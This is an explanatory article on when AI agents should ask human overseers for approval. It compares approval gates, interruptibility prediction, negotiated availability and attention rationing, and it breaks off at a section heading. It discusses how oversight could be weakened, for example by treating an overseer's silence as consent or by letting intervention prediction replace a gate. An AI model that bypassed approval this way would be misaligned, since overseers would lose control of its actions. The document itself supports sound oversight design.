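# When AI agents should ask for human approval: predicting availability or negotiating it

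## What happens when an AI agent stops to ask a person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools. It can open files, run commands, send email or pay an invoice, and it may work for minutes or hours between messages from its user. Chatbot exchanges are often short and self-contained, as OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) notes. The line between agents and chatbots is blurry, because chatbots also use tools. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60.3% of turns (a turn is one user message and the work that follows it) in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% of turns in the chatbot ChatGPT.

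Users and companies let AI agents take some actions only with a person's permission. To get permission for a specific action, the agent sends an approval request to its overseer, the person whose sign-off it needs. Overseers have meetings and other work, so the agent has to find a time when the overseer can respond. People disagree about how to find such times, and have since before AI agents existed.

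Suppose that at 10:40 an agent that handles a company's purchasing has a $40,000 supplier payment ready to send. The payment is due at 14:00, and the agent needs sign-off from its overseer, who is giving a presentation until 11:30. That leaves two and a half hours after the presentation, which is plenty unless the overseer goes straight into another commitment.

### The suspend-and-resume cycle

To make the payment, the model behind the agent writes a call to a payment tool, specifying the payee, the amount and the account. An approval gate then stops the call before any money moves. The gate is ordinary program code outside the model that blocks an action until a person permits it. It runs whatever the model has concluded, so it blocks the call even if the model misreads an instruction to ask first.

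Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, a guide to a Google toolkit for building AI applications, includes an approval check only a few lines long. Before a tool runs a command on a computer, it checks whether the command is risky. If it is and nobody has approved it, the tool halts and passes the request to the user's application. How well this works depends on how accurately the tool identifies risky commands. The guide lists payments among the common reasons for a halt, and one of its examples is a transfer of $50.

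Products differ in what happens after an agent stops, but AG-UI, a protocol for connecting agents to user-facing applications, specifies one version in detail. The agent first saves the conversation and anything else it will need to continue. It then ends its run, reporting an interrupt as the cause and listing the open requests. Because the run is over and its state is saved, the person can answer seconds or days later.

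The application shows the request to the overseer, who can approve the payment, refuse it, drop the request or, if the tool allows it, approve with changes such as a corrected amount. The application then passes the answer into a new run on the same thread, the continuing record of one piece of work. The agent makes the payment or continues without it. An auditor can later see the proposed payment, the overseer's decision with any edits, and the outcome. Genkit also guards against forged answers by accepting only those that match a request in the session's own history.

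Some of AG-UI's rules affect timing. A request can have an expiry time, and a later answer produces an error instead of a payment. While a request is open, the thread accepts new input only if it includes an answer to that request. One reply must also address every open request from the run. If the agent had requested approval for three payments together, the overseer could approve two and cancel the third, but could not approve two now and decide on the third later. The rules do not cover when to show the overseer a request, which is the choice that matters at 10:40, so whoever builds the application has to decide.

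### Approval requests, clarification questions and notifications

An agent may also pause to ask a clarification question, which requests missing information that the agent might be able to find by itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows two Codex agents that have paused for the same person. One is compiling daily sales figures and needs to know which time zone determines when each day starts and ends. The other is working on an online checkout and needs to know whether a customer may use a coupon and a loyalty discount together. Answers to questions like these may already be in old records or the software's tests, so an agent can keep looking after it asks. In the paper's mathematical model, the agent withdraws its question if it finds the answer before the person gets to the question.

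An agent cannot get permission for a payment by searching records. Even if it finds the invoice, the contract and the overseer's approval of last month's bill, it still may not send the money unless a standing rule allows it. The overseer sets such rules in advance, marking each class of actions as allow, ask or never. This limits how far research on clarification applies to approval. Wang and colleagues give each missing piece of information a probability *p* that the records contain it. An approval request looks like the special case *p* = 0, in which searching is wasted effort and the agent has to ask the person. This is an inference, since their study concerns clarification questions.

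A notification tells the overseer that something has happened, such as a payment going out, and the agent carries on whether or not anyone reads it. An approval request may look and sound exactly the same on a phone, but if the overseer ignores it, the agent doesn't make the payment.

### Whether to ask, when to ask, and what to do meanwhile

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) says that an agent must decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control, while allowing for slow replies and actions already under way. That list combines three decisions worth separating: whether to ask, when to ask, and what to do until the answer comes.

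Whether an agent should ask depends mostly on the action. Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant that may well be free to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. When to ask depends far more on the overseer, who needs time, context and expertise to give a useful answer. What the agent should do while it waits depends on how much of its remaining work can go ahead without that answer.

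A simple gate settles all of this with one rule: payments above a set amount need approval. When the agent reaches such a payment, it immediately sends a request and stops. At 10:40, the overseer gets a pop-up, quite possibly on the laptop they are presenting from, and the agent sits idle until somebody clicks.

It need not work that way. The same rule about amounts is compatible with a silent request at 10:40 that the overseer finds at 11:30, or with a request that the agent holds back until then while it checks the next batch of invoices. The decisions do affect one another. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other useful work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the answer can arrive while it works. They therefore recommend interfaces that let agents keep working after they ask, which sits awkwardly with a protocol that ends the run and closes the thread until every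 request has an answer. (An agent could still get on with something else in another thread.)

Staffing can affect whether an agent asks a person at all. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds the company can adjust when it is short-staffed.

Evidence about one decision does not settle the others. Even if an agent knew for certain that its overseer would be free at 11:34, it would still have to decide whether a $40,000 payment needs a signature. It would also need a default on silence, which is what it does if no answer arrives in time.

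### One person, several agents

The timing of a request matters little when one person is watching one agent, but by 2026 this was less often the case. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working alone for longer. The longer an agent runs unattended, the more likely its user is to be busy with something else, sometimes another agent, when a request arrives.

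Johnston and colleagues measured the largest number of agents each Codex user ran at once during the week before 11 June 2026, counting only overlaps of more than 30 seconds between separate threads. The share who never ran two at once was 67.4% among users on organisational accounts and 63.9% among individual users. Most of the others peaked at two. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% never ran two at once, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point in the week. Staff at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day.

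Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI as a view of what may come elsewhere, not as a typical workplace, since its staff know the models well and face no limits on use. So for most Codex users in June 2026, agents competed little or not at all for one person's attention. This competition was already normal for a minority, and the number of active users had grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year.

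The second body of evidence also comes from inside an AI company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees, and concludes that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's model, according to an article on the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose title quotes an employee describing the job. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%.

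The reported 80% doesn't separate approvals from other input, such as the next instruction after an agent has finished, so approvals could account for a far smaller share. Waiting also doesn't necessarily harm the business. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In the supplier payment example, the company loses nothing if the agent waits from 10:40 to 11:30, as long as the money leaves by 14:00.

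Hochstein points to a different shortage, reading time. At 250 words a minute, a person in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read what their agents write in a week. A person in engineering and research would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week. An overseer in that position will often have to judge a request without having read the work that led to it. They may also be prone to approval fatigue, in which people review requests less carefully as the requests pile up.

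Hochstein quotes one Anthropic engineer from the study, who compared the agents to small children who say "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" in the same tone as a child with a bleeding finger. Hochstein thinks the agents can't judge when to compete for the engineer's attention because they lack a good model of the engineer's goals and current state. That may be right, but the engineer complained only that the requests gave no sign of how much was at stake, and an agent with full access to the engineer's calendar could make the same mistake. Anthropic's staff have tried at least one remedy that addresses the stakes directly, an agent that triages requests from other agents.

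### Four positions on the 10:40 payment

One research tradition holds that the agent should consult an interruptibility model, a statistical model that uses sensors, activity logs or calendars to estimate how acceptable or disruptive an interruption is to a person at a given moment. Its critics defend negotiated availability, the view that the two parties settle whether and when someone is available by communicating with each other. The agent would then have to ask when the overseer is available and accept an answer such as "after half past eleven". On a third view, the decision depends on the consequences of the action, so the agent should weigh the harm of a wrong payment against the cost of delay, meaning what is lost for each unit of time the payment waits. The fourth view is that the overseer's attention is scarce and should be rationed among all the agents that draw on it, for example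 through an interruption budget, a cap on how many discretionary questions an agent may ask in one task.

The sensing researchers and their critics wrote about human callers and notifications, not AI approval, so any lesson drawn from their studies for an agent and its overseer is an inference. A human caller can hear in a colleague's voice that the moment is bad and offer to ring back. Most notifications require no decision, and the recipient can leave them unread without holding anything up. The approval request at 10:40 requires the overseer to make a judgement about $40,000, and the payment stays blocked until they do.

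## The case for predicting when the overseer can be interrupted

The best argument for prediction is that an interruptibility model can estimate whether the overseer has time without taking any of their attention. At 10:40, an agent needs approval for a $40,000 payment while its overseer is giving a presentation. A message asking whether the overseer has time would itself be an interruption, and it could do harm even if nobody answered it. *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, 2005) cites experiments in which instant-message notifications disrupted people's work even when they ignored the notifications.

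The overseer could silence all requests during the presentation, but that would silence urgent ones too, and people forget to turn requests back on afterwards. *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (Fogarty, Ko and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier phone system with a do-not-disturb flag that people set by hand. They forgot to clear it so often that others stopped trusting it and ignored it.

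People often don't need a flag to know whether they can interrupt someone. Someone walking past an open office door can usually tell within seconds whether to go in, from things anyone could observe, such as a conversation or a phone call. A computer with suitable sensors should therefore be able to make the same judgement. Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues (2003) set out to test this in an earlier paper also called *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*. Prediction would also help an overseer with several agents, because one estimate could serve them all, whereas each agent that asked about availability would add another message. This last point is an inference from research on human callers.

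### Four offices at Carnegie Mellon

Both sensor papers report on the same four people at Carnegie Mellon University. Each person managed the day-to-day work of a large department or graduate programme from a private office whose door was almost always open. The researchers put a camera and a microphone in each office for 14 to 22 working days and collected 602 hours of recordings.

About twice an hour, at random times, a loudspeaker prompted the occupant to rate their current interruptibility from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). Occupants were present for 672 prompts and did not answer 54, nearly always because they were on the phone or had a visitor. The researchers counted the unanswered prompts as 5s, which brought the number of 5s to 215, or 32% of the total.

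Building sensors is slow and expensive, so the researchers simulated them first. Paid coders watched the five minutes before each prompt, 56 hours in all, and marked what a sensor might have picked up in each 15-second stretch. They looked for 24 kinds of event or situation, including talking, typing, phone calls, visitors and a closed door. This is called a Wizard of Oz study, because a person behind the scenes does the machine's work. The researchers turned these marks into almost 500 features, such as the number of stretches with talking in the last half-minute. They then trained several standard types of statistical model to predict the ratings, and tested each one on ratings left out of its training. They concentrated on telling 5s from everything else, because a system most needs to avoid interrupting at the worst moments.

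For comparison, 40 people, mostly students, watched clips of the 15 or 30 seconds before a prompt and guessed the rating. None recognised the workers. The researchers told them to imagine walking into the office and deciding whether to interrupt. On the full five-point scale they were right 30.7% of the time, barely better than the 29.4% they would have scored by always answering 5. When the task was simplified to judging whether the rating was a 5, they were right 76.9% of the time. Longer clips didn't help, and the most confident observers did no better than the rest.

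In half of all guesses, the observer rated the worker as more interruptible than the worker had, and in only 19% as less. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt may be biased towards seeing others as available. If they are right, the person who wants an answer is a poor judge of when to interrupt, which is a case for leaving that judgement to a model trained on ratings by the people interrupted.

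### What the accuracies mean per hundred requests

The results for the simpler question were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy | Errors per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "not highly non-interruptible" | 68.0% | 32.0 |
| One simulated sensor: is anyone talking? | 75.9% | 24.1 |
| Human observers | 76.9% | 23.1 |
| Real microphone, with simulated phone, keyboard and mouse sensors and the time of day | 76.9% | 23.1 |
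| Five simulated sensors that would be easy to build | 79.2% | 20.8 |
| Best model, choosing from all simulated sensors | 82.4% | 17.6 |

Suppose agents sent these four workers 100 approval requests at random moments. Agents that always asked immediately would interrupt at a highly non-interruptible moment 32 times. The best model would make 17 or 18 errors, including both needless delays and bad interruptions. This is an inference, since nobody in the study was approving anything for an AI agent.

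Hudson and colleagues break down the errors of a slightly weaker model, which was 78.1% accurate. Out of 100 requests, it would let through 14.4 that should have waited and needlessly delay 7.4. The overseer would get fewer than half as many bad interruptions as if the agent always asked at once.

A system can also trade one kind of error for the other. Another model, tuned to be more cautious, cut bad interruptions to 10.4 per hundred but raised needless delays to 14.7. Its accuracy fell to 74.9%, yet an overseer who minds interruptions much more than delays would prefer it. But when the researchers pushed bad interruptions down to 2 per hundred, accuracy dropped to 40%, and about 58 requests in every hundred were delayed needlessly.

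Most of the models' accuracy came from detecting whether anyone was talking. That one simulated sensor did almost as well as the human observers, and the 30 most informative features all concerned talking or the telephone. The easy-to-build set added only the phone, the keyboard, the mouse and the time of day. The researchers then replaced the coders' marks for talking with automatic analysis of sound from their office microphone. The resulting model still matched the observers, even though the microphone had picked up a lot of noise from the recording computer's fan. The overseer giving a presentation at 10:40 would be an easy case for such a system because they would be talking.

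The 82.4% may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers searched hundreds of features for the combination that worked best on 672 ratings. The comparison with people also needs care, because the observers judged only a subset of the prompts. Always guessing "not a 5" on that subset would have scored 70.6%, so the observers beat guessing by about 6 points, compared with 14 for the best model. But they were strangers who saw only a few seconds of video. An assistant who had worked with the overseer for years might well do better, as the researchers acknowledge.

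### Other kinds of worker

Four university administrators with open doors are a narrow sample, and much of their work is talking to people. For *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004), Fogarty, Hudson and Lai therefore put real sensors in the offices of ten employees of a corporate research laboratory. The sensors detected talking, movement, the position of the door and whether the phone was off the hook, while software logged keyboard and mouse activity and the programs in use. The employees gave 975 ratings.

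| Group | Always guessing "not a 5" | Model | Share of 5s the model caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two managers | 70.3% | 87.7% | 81% |
| Five researchers | 68.0% | 81.1% | 61% |
| Three interns | 73.6% | 80.1% | 37% |
| All ten, with one shared model | 70.1% | 79.5% | 46% |

The accuracies held up well outside the original group. However, the last column shows that the shared model missed more than half of the moments it was built to detect. Its 79.5% accuracy came mainly from correctly classifying the far more common moments when interruption was tolerable.

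The differences between the groups make sense. The phone was the best single clue for the managers, while for the administrators it was whether anyone was talking. The researchers spent much of their time programming, and their model also used mouse activity inside a programming tool. The interns shared offices, so the talking the microphone picked up was often someone else's.

The same study suggests that an organisation could start with ordinary laptops. With only the built-in microphone and a record of computer activity, the managers' model still reached 86.8%, though the researchers' fell to 76.8%. Data from the managers also improved the early predictions for the researchers, so a new user's model could start with other people's data. It would still need some personal ratings, and collecting them means interrupting people. One intern found the prompts so annoying that she asked the team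 to take the sensors away.

Fogarty, Ko and colleagues then studied people who were concentrating but not talking. In a laboratory, 20 participants spent 70 minutes fixing and extending a small drawing program. Every three minutes or so, an icon flashed to announce a mental-arithmetic problem, which they could open when they liked. The researchers measured interruptibility by how long participants took to click. The 475 delays fell into three clusters averaging about 2, 7 and 43 seconds. A model that used only events in the programming tool distinguished the quick responses from the slower ones with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for assuming that everyone was always interruptible.

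Recent editing was the best predictor, and participants tended to finish an edit before they responded, which suggests that tasks have natural breakpoints. These results may apply to overseers of coding agents better than the office studies do, but these results are weaker, and the participants worked alone on a set task.

### Biometric sensors and the FlowLight

A person who is thinking hard may be neither talking nor typing. Researchers have tried to detect such moments from physical signals. Züger and Fritz (2015) used sensors for brain activity, skin conductance, skin temperature and pulse to predict when software developers could be interrupted. *Sensing Interruptibility in the Office* (2018), a field study, used both biometric and computer-activity sensors. More recently, Maleck and Gross (2026) present interruption-management systems that depend on cognitive load in *From Lab to Field*.

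When Züger, Fritz and others built a system for everyday use, however, they left out the body sensors because they judged that the accurate ones were still too invasive to wear for long periods. *Reducing Interruptions at Work* (Züger, Corley and colleagues, 2017) tested this system, FlowLight, a small lamp on a worker's desk or cubicle wall. The lamp shines green when the worker is available, red when they are busy and yellow when they are away, and pulses red for "do not disturb".

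The software behind the lamp added up keystrokes, clicks, scrolling and mouse movement over the last three minutes and compared the total with the user's range over previous days. In the main version, activity in the top 9% counted as busy and in the top 4% as "do not disturb". Early users complained that a short burst of typing could turn the lamp red, so the researchers later made the software wait for more sustained activity. Calendar entries and a manual setting could also change the colour.

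The researchers installed FlowLight for 449 people at 15 sites of one company in 12 countries. They report that it reduced interruptions by 46%, based on 36 people who logged their own interruptions before and after the lamp arrived, and whose daily average fell from 4.1 to 2.2. Some may have forgotten to log interruptions, and there was no control group. Still, the drop was large, severe interruptions also fell, and 85.5% of all participants were still using the system after two months.

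FlowLight is good evidence that a rough estimate of availability can be useful. Of the 183 people who completed a survey, 71% agreed that the lamp showed their availability accurately, even though 64% reported times when it had been wrong, such as staying green during difficult debugging. The researchers used three versions of the software during the study and found no significant difference in their effects. This could mean that modest accuracy is enough, or that much of the effect came from the lamp reminding colleagues that interruptions are disruptive. Earlier tools that displayed automatic estimates only on colleagues' screens had not reduced in-person interruptions, and Züger and colleagues attribute FlowLight's effect to the combination of an automatic estimate and a visible lamp.

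An AI agent could read the estimate directly, without the lamp. Its designers could program it to respect a red status, so it wouldn't need the social pressure that the lamp seems to create. But colleagues sometimes ignored a red lamp on purpose, and about a third of the people interviewed volunteered that they would still interrupt for something important. An agent needs some way to make the same exception.

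### From a probability to a decision

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz and colleagues worked on this problem in the late 1990s under the name "attention-sensitive alerting". Their systems compared the expected disruption from interrupting a person with the expected loss from holding a message back. Horvitz used similar reasoning to decide when software should act, ask or do nothing in mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the software can take the next step. One prototype, Priorities, estimated the importance of incoming email from its text. According to Fogarty, Ko and colleagues, it could also factor in when a person was likely to be available on a given device before forwarding a message to their phone.

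For an approval request, the rule is to ask now if the expected harm from interrupting now is less than the expected harm from interrupting later plus the harm from the delay.

Suppose that interrupting the overseer does 10 units of harm if they are highly non-interruptible and 2 otherwise, and that the company measures the harm from delay in the same units. At 10:40, during the presentation, the model estimates a probability of 0.8 that the overseer is highly non-interruptible. Its estimate for 11:30, 50 minutes later, is 0.2.

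- Asking now has an expected cost of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 2) = 8.4.
- Asking at 11:30 has an expected cost of (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 2) = 3.6, plus the cost of 50 minutes' delay.

Waiting 50 minutes reduces the expected harm from interruption by 4.8, or 0.096 a minute. The agent should wait if each minute of delay does less harm than that, and ask now if it does more. In general, the break-even harm per minute of delay is the fall in the probability of a bad interruption (here 0.6) times the extra harm a bad interruption does compared with an ordinary one (here 8), divided by the length of the wait.

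This also determines how sure the agent must be that the overseer is free. With the same figures for 11:30 and no penalty for delay, the agent should ask at 10:40 only if the probability that the overseer is highly non-interruptible is below 0.2. With a delay penalty of 0.05 a minute, that threshold rises to about 0.51. The programmers' model recognised 75% of interruptible moments and 68% of the others at one threshold, and 90% and 46% at another. Overall accuracy was nearly the same at both, so a designer has to choose between them by weighing the penalties for interruption and delay.

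The 78.1% model from the Carnegie Mellon offices comes fairly close to supplying probabilities like 0.8 and 0.2. When it predicted that a worker was highly non-interruptible, it was right 70% of the time, and when it predicted the opposite, the worker was highly non-interruptible 19% of the time. But these figures only describe the present moment. A microphone at 10:40 can't detect whether the overseer will be talking at 11:30, so the agent needs a forecast from a calendar or past habits. Horvitz's later system Coordinate used both devices and calendars to forecast when people would be present and available. Fogarty, Hudson and Lai describe work by Begole and colleagues that could infer a regular meeting when someone left their computer for an hour at the same time every Wednesday.

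Even quite poor forecasts can lead to the same decision. Suppose the agent can't predict what the overseer will be doing at 11:30, so it uses the Carnegie Mellon average, a 32% chance of being highly non-interruptible. Suppose also that its estimate for 10:40 is only 70%. Asking now then costs 7.6 and asking later costs 4.56, before counting the delay. The agent would still wait unless delay cost more than about 0.06 a minute, down from 0.096 with the earlier forecasts. The most persuasive feature of the predictive approach is that the model only has to be good enough to show that one moment is probably better than another.

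A cost per minute does not always describe delay well. Delaying the supplier payment costs nothing until 14:00, but after that the company may owe a late fee. If being late costs 200, the agent should wait only if doing so raises the chance of missing the deadline by less than 2.4 percentage points, since 2.4% of 200 is 4.8. The added risk could easily be higher than that if the overseer might go straight from the presentation into another meeting. In that case, the agent would do better to ask at 10:40, even though it is a bad moment to interrupt.

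The interruptibility model cannot estimate how much harm a delay would do or how important the request is. Hudson and colleagues deliberately left importance out of their study to keep it manageable, and expected any system that used their models to assess it separately. In an example from *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a personal assistant picks up a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and the assistant can summarise the messages later. If the messages were about a child on the way to hospital, they would come first instead, even though the user would be just as busy. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but it does make estimation a permanent part of the design, since the assistant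 must infer its user's condition as well as perceive the outside world.

Fogarty and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon note that people keep reassessing whether to interrupt someone as they approach. They watch for signs such as avoided eye contact and may still back off. The researchers recommended that systems use predictions to rule out the worst moments and negotiate during the rest. In the payment example, the agent could stay silent until 11:30 and then send a discreet request that the overseer could put off.

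### Predicting when a user will step in

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have since applied prediction to AI agents, with a different target. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent that works in a web browser. Half the tasks were standard ones, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the other half themselves. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The dataset, CowCorpus, contains 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 user steps from 400 tasks.

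Users stepped in to correct mistakes, steer the agent towards preferences they hadn't mentioned, and help with awkward parts of websites such as drop-down menus. Some rarely intervened, some tended to take over late and finish the job themselves, and others tended to make short corrections and hand control back.

The researchers trained language models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. Each model received the task history, the current web page and the agent's proposed action. They left out users who never intervened and tested the models on 251 steps from tasks not used in training.

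The best model, a trained version of the open-weight model Gemma 27B, correctly predicted whether the user would intervene on 85.3% of the steps. A rule that never predicted an intervention would have scored the same, because users left most steps alone. The model's published precision and recall imply that it predicted 16 interventions, got eight of them right and missed another 29. Unlike the rule, it found some interventions, but only about one in five.

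Guo and colleagues report an improvement of 61.4–63.4 percentage points over untrained models, from a very low starting point. Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost nine steps in ten, so much of its gain came from predicting far fewer. The trained model scored 0.303 out of 1 on a measure that also penalises false alarms according to how far they fall from the real intervention. Claude 4 Sonnet from 2025, the best untrained commercial model tested, scored 0.293, though newer models may do better.

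The researchers also built the prediction into a working agent, which asked for help only when it predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings of the experience were 36.8% higher on average than those for the original agent. Twelve of them had never used the original, so most of this comparison is between different people. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent asked at the right steps.

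The CowCorpus models estimate whether the person will object to, correct or take over the agent's work. If the supplier's account number had changed since last month, a good intervention model would give a high probability of intervention at 10:40 whether the overseer was presenting or sitting idle. That prediction would help the agent decide whether to ask. To decide when to ask, the agent could use an interruptibility model, which estimates the state of the person.

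The CowCorpus participants were also at their screens, watching the agent work. A busy overseer might not step in because they weren't looking. A model trained on records from such overseers could predict no objections during presentations. That is an inference, since the study had no absent overseers, but it is a good reason not to treat a lack of intervention as consent. The risk is greatest where predicting interventions replaces an approval gate. An agent that paused only when the best CowCorpus model predicted an intervention would have carried on at 29 of the 37 test steps where users stepped in.

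## The case that availability is agreed between two parties

An interruptibility model treats availability as a fact about the overseer, which an agent can estimate before it makes contact. Researchers who watched how office workers get hold of one another concluded instead that the two people negotiate availability between them. They saw colleagues settle whether and when to talk in very short exchanges, sometimes no more than a word and a glance. Applying these findings to AI agents is an inference, as it is with the sensor studies.

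### Messages that people could ignore

Nardi, Whittaker and Bradner (2000), in *Interaction and Outeraction*, describe how 20 people used instant messaging when it was still fairly new to offices. Seven worked for a telecommunications company, 12 for an internet company and one independently. The researchers interviewed them at work and watched some of them deal with incoming messages.

Conversations often began with a message containing only the other person's name, such as "Suzi?" If Suzi replied, the two had what Nardi and colleagues call an "attentional contract", an explicit agreement that the conversation could go ahead. People also used messages such as "Is this a good time to call?" to negotiate phone calls and visits.

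The researchers explain the habit by an imbalance between the two people. Whoever starts a conversation chooses a time and topic that suit them, while the recipient has to interrupt something else. People often feel obliged to answer a ringing phone. Most of the people in the study felt they could ignore an instant message without giving offence, because the sender couldn't be sure they were there. The message stayed on the screen until they were ready. One marketing manager had written twice to an elusive colleague on the opposite coast and heard nothing. When the colleague's name appeared online, the manager asked whether he had time to talk. The colleague said he was busy for five minutes and would call back, which he did.

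In *Making Space for Stories*, Aoki and Woodruff (2005) looked more closely at the freedom not to answer. They gave push-to-talk radios to seven college students who were friends. One of them asked another why he didn't use instant messaging at work, repeated the question when he missed it, and then waited 3 minutes and 13 seconds for the answer. He didn't apologise for the gap and she didn't ask about it. These radios transmit only while the speaker holds down a button, so she couldn't hear whether he was busy. Aoki and Woodruff argue that designers should sometimes preserve this ambiguity, since it lets people be slow to respond without seeming rude. An accurate display of availability would remove it, because colleagues who could see that someone was free would know they were being ignored.

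A later paper, *Beyond Bandwidth* (Nardi, 2005), treats finding out whether someone is around as a first step and making the connection as a second. Nardi cites a study of a workplace chat system in which 13% of all messages concerned availability. That shows how much people needed the second step and how much of their messaging it took up.

### Managers who wanted to be interrupted

In *I'd Be Overwhelmed, But It's Just One More Thing to Do* (2002), James Hudson, Christensen and colleagues studied 12 managers at IBM's research division. (James Hudson is not the Hudson of the Carnegie Mellon sensor studies.) Each manager carried a pager for a week, which prompted them at random moments to report what they were doing, who they were with and how they would feel about an interruption. The managers completed 295 of these surveys, and the researchers then interviewed them.

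The managers needed time alone, so they shut their doors, blocked out time in their calendars or stayed at home. But they also regarded interruptions as part of the job. Interruptions brought them useful information and let them deal with problems early. The most disruptive ones came too late, when something had already become a crisis. One manager was unhappy to discover that people sometimes kept news back because the office door was closed.

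That complaint is a problem for inferring availability from signals. The manager had closed the door, and the visitors correctly understood what that meant. They still made what the manager considered the wrong decision, because they could not tell from the door how much the manager would have wanted that particular news.

Hudson and colleagues conclude that the acceptability of an interruption is "a socially constructed phenomenon", and that an interruption's priority varies with the current task. They add that when social cues fail, people can usually repair the damage by talking, but when a computer filter fails, people feel only anger and sometimes helplessness. This is plausible, but they did not test a filter.

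The pager data offer more support for prediction, because they show patterns that a system could learn from a calendar and a clock. When managers were alone, they tended to find interruptions awkward until about 10:30 or 11:00, then became more open to them until about 13:00, and were open again from 14:00 to 16:00. They also minded interruptions more in planned meetings than in unplanned ones. Hudson and colleagues suggest using the best moment available rather than holding messages for an ideal one, which rarely comes.

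The pager question was about an interruption by "someone", with no name or reason given. The answers could therefore show a daily rhythm but not the exceptions that managers described in the interviews. The Carnegie Mellon ratings, which the sensor models predicted with about 80% accuracy, were also about interruptions in general.

### A camera in the corridor

The most detailed study of the negotiation itself is *Managing Availability* (Wiberg and Whittaker, 2005). For three months, they ran a motion-triggered camera that covered one academic's office, the hallway outside and a copying room. It recorded 120 attempts to start a conversation. On average, people took seven seconds and 2.1 turns to get from the first request to an agreement to talk, counting gestures and wordless sounds as turns. The conversation began directly in 93% of cases, and in the other 7% the two people agreed to talk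 later.

In one recording, a colleague walked up to the academic's door, stamping her feet a little more loudly than usual, and waited. He looked up, looked back at the screen to note his place, looked at her again and said "Yes?" In another, a colleague suggested coffee. The academic accepted without taking his eyes off an email, held up a hand, and was ready four seconds later.

In both cases the academic agreed to talk before the main conversation began, and only the exact time was left to settle. Wiberg and Whittaker found that people generally negotiated when to talk rather than what to talk about, probably because they could guess the topic from who was asking.

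The interruptions may have been disruptive despite the high success rate. While agreeing to talk, recipients turned back to their work an average of 2.9 times to check where they had got to or to leave themselves a reminder, such as a paper placed on the keyboard. Wiberg and Whittaker also cite earlier research in which interrupted people failed to return to their previous activity 45% of the time. Someone may say yes at the door because saying no would be rude, so a negotiation can show that a person will accept an interruption without showing how much it disrupts them.

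### The Negotiator

Wiberg and Whittaker then built a system, the Negotiator, to support the same kind of exchange when the two people are in different places. The caller moves a slider to show when they want to talk, usually right away. The recipient sees the caller's name and the proposed time, and either accepts or moves a second slider to a later time. The two can go back and forth until one presses a button marked "done deal". The system then adds the call to a list of commitments.

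The recipient can word a proposal as "I'll call you back in 10 minutes", "Call me back in 10 minutes" or "I am available in 10 minutes". The caller can't give a reason for the call, because people in the corridor had rarely given one. The caller can show that a call is urgent only by continuing to ask for an immediate conversation.

To test the system, the researchers asked 40 people to watch technical videos and remember the details. The videos ran in three 15-minute sessions with two 10-minute breaks. Half the participants watched undisturbed. The other 20 each received about eight requests for an urgent phone call. The experimenter timed the requests to coincide with the harder parts of the videos. Participants had to schedule each call for a break or for after the experiment. Ten used the Negotiator to do this, and ten used pen and paper.

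| Group | People | Memory score | Seconds per exchange | Exchanges per negotiation | Successful negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | 20 | 78% | – | – | – |
| Negotiator | 10 | 75% | 9.3 | 2.8 | 91% |
| Pen and paper | 10 | 59% | 18.6 | 3.1 | 90% |

The Negotiator users remembered the videos about as well as people who were not interrupted. The three-point difference was not statistically significant, although with only ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The pen-and-paper users did much worse.

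Both groups were equally successful at arranging their calls, so the benefit of the Negotiator was that it took less attention. Multiplying the averages gives about 26 seconds per negotiation with the Negotiator and 58 seconds with pen and paper. Over eight requests, that is roughly three and a half minutes versus nearly eight, out of 45 minutes of video. Negotiating is itself an interruption, and a clumsy tool can make it a bad one. Even some Negotiator users found waiting for a caller's response distracting and kept glancing at the sliders instead of the video.

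The experiment compared two ways of negotiating but did not test a system that chose the time for participants. Because the breaks came at fixed times, a program that knew the timetable could have held every call until the next break without disturbing anyone. But it would also have delayed any emergency call, and the researchers had told participants that a call might be an emergency.

There are other reasons for caution. One experimenter played all five callers while sitting beside the participant, and he bargained by a simple rule, usually proposing a time about halfway between the participant's suggestion and the present. All the requests had equal status. The researchers also counted an unanswered request as a failed negotiation, although the freedom to leave a message unanswered was among the things instant-messaging users had valued most.

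### Why people offered to call back

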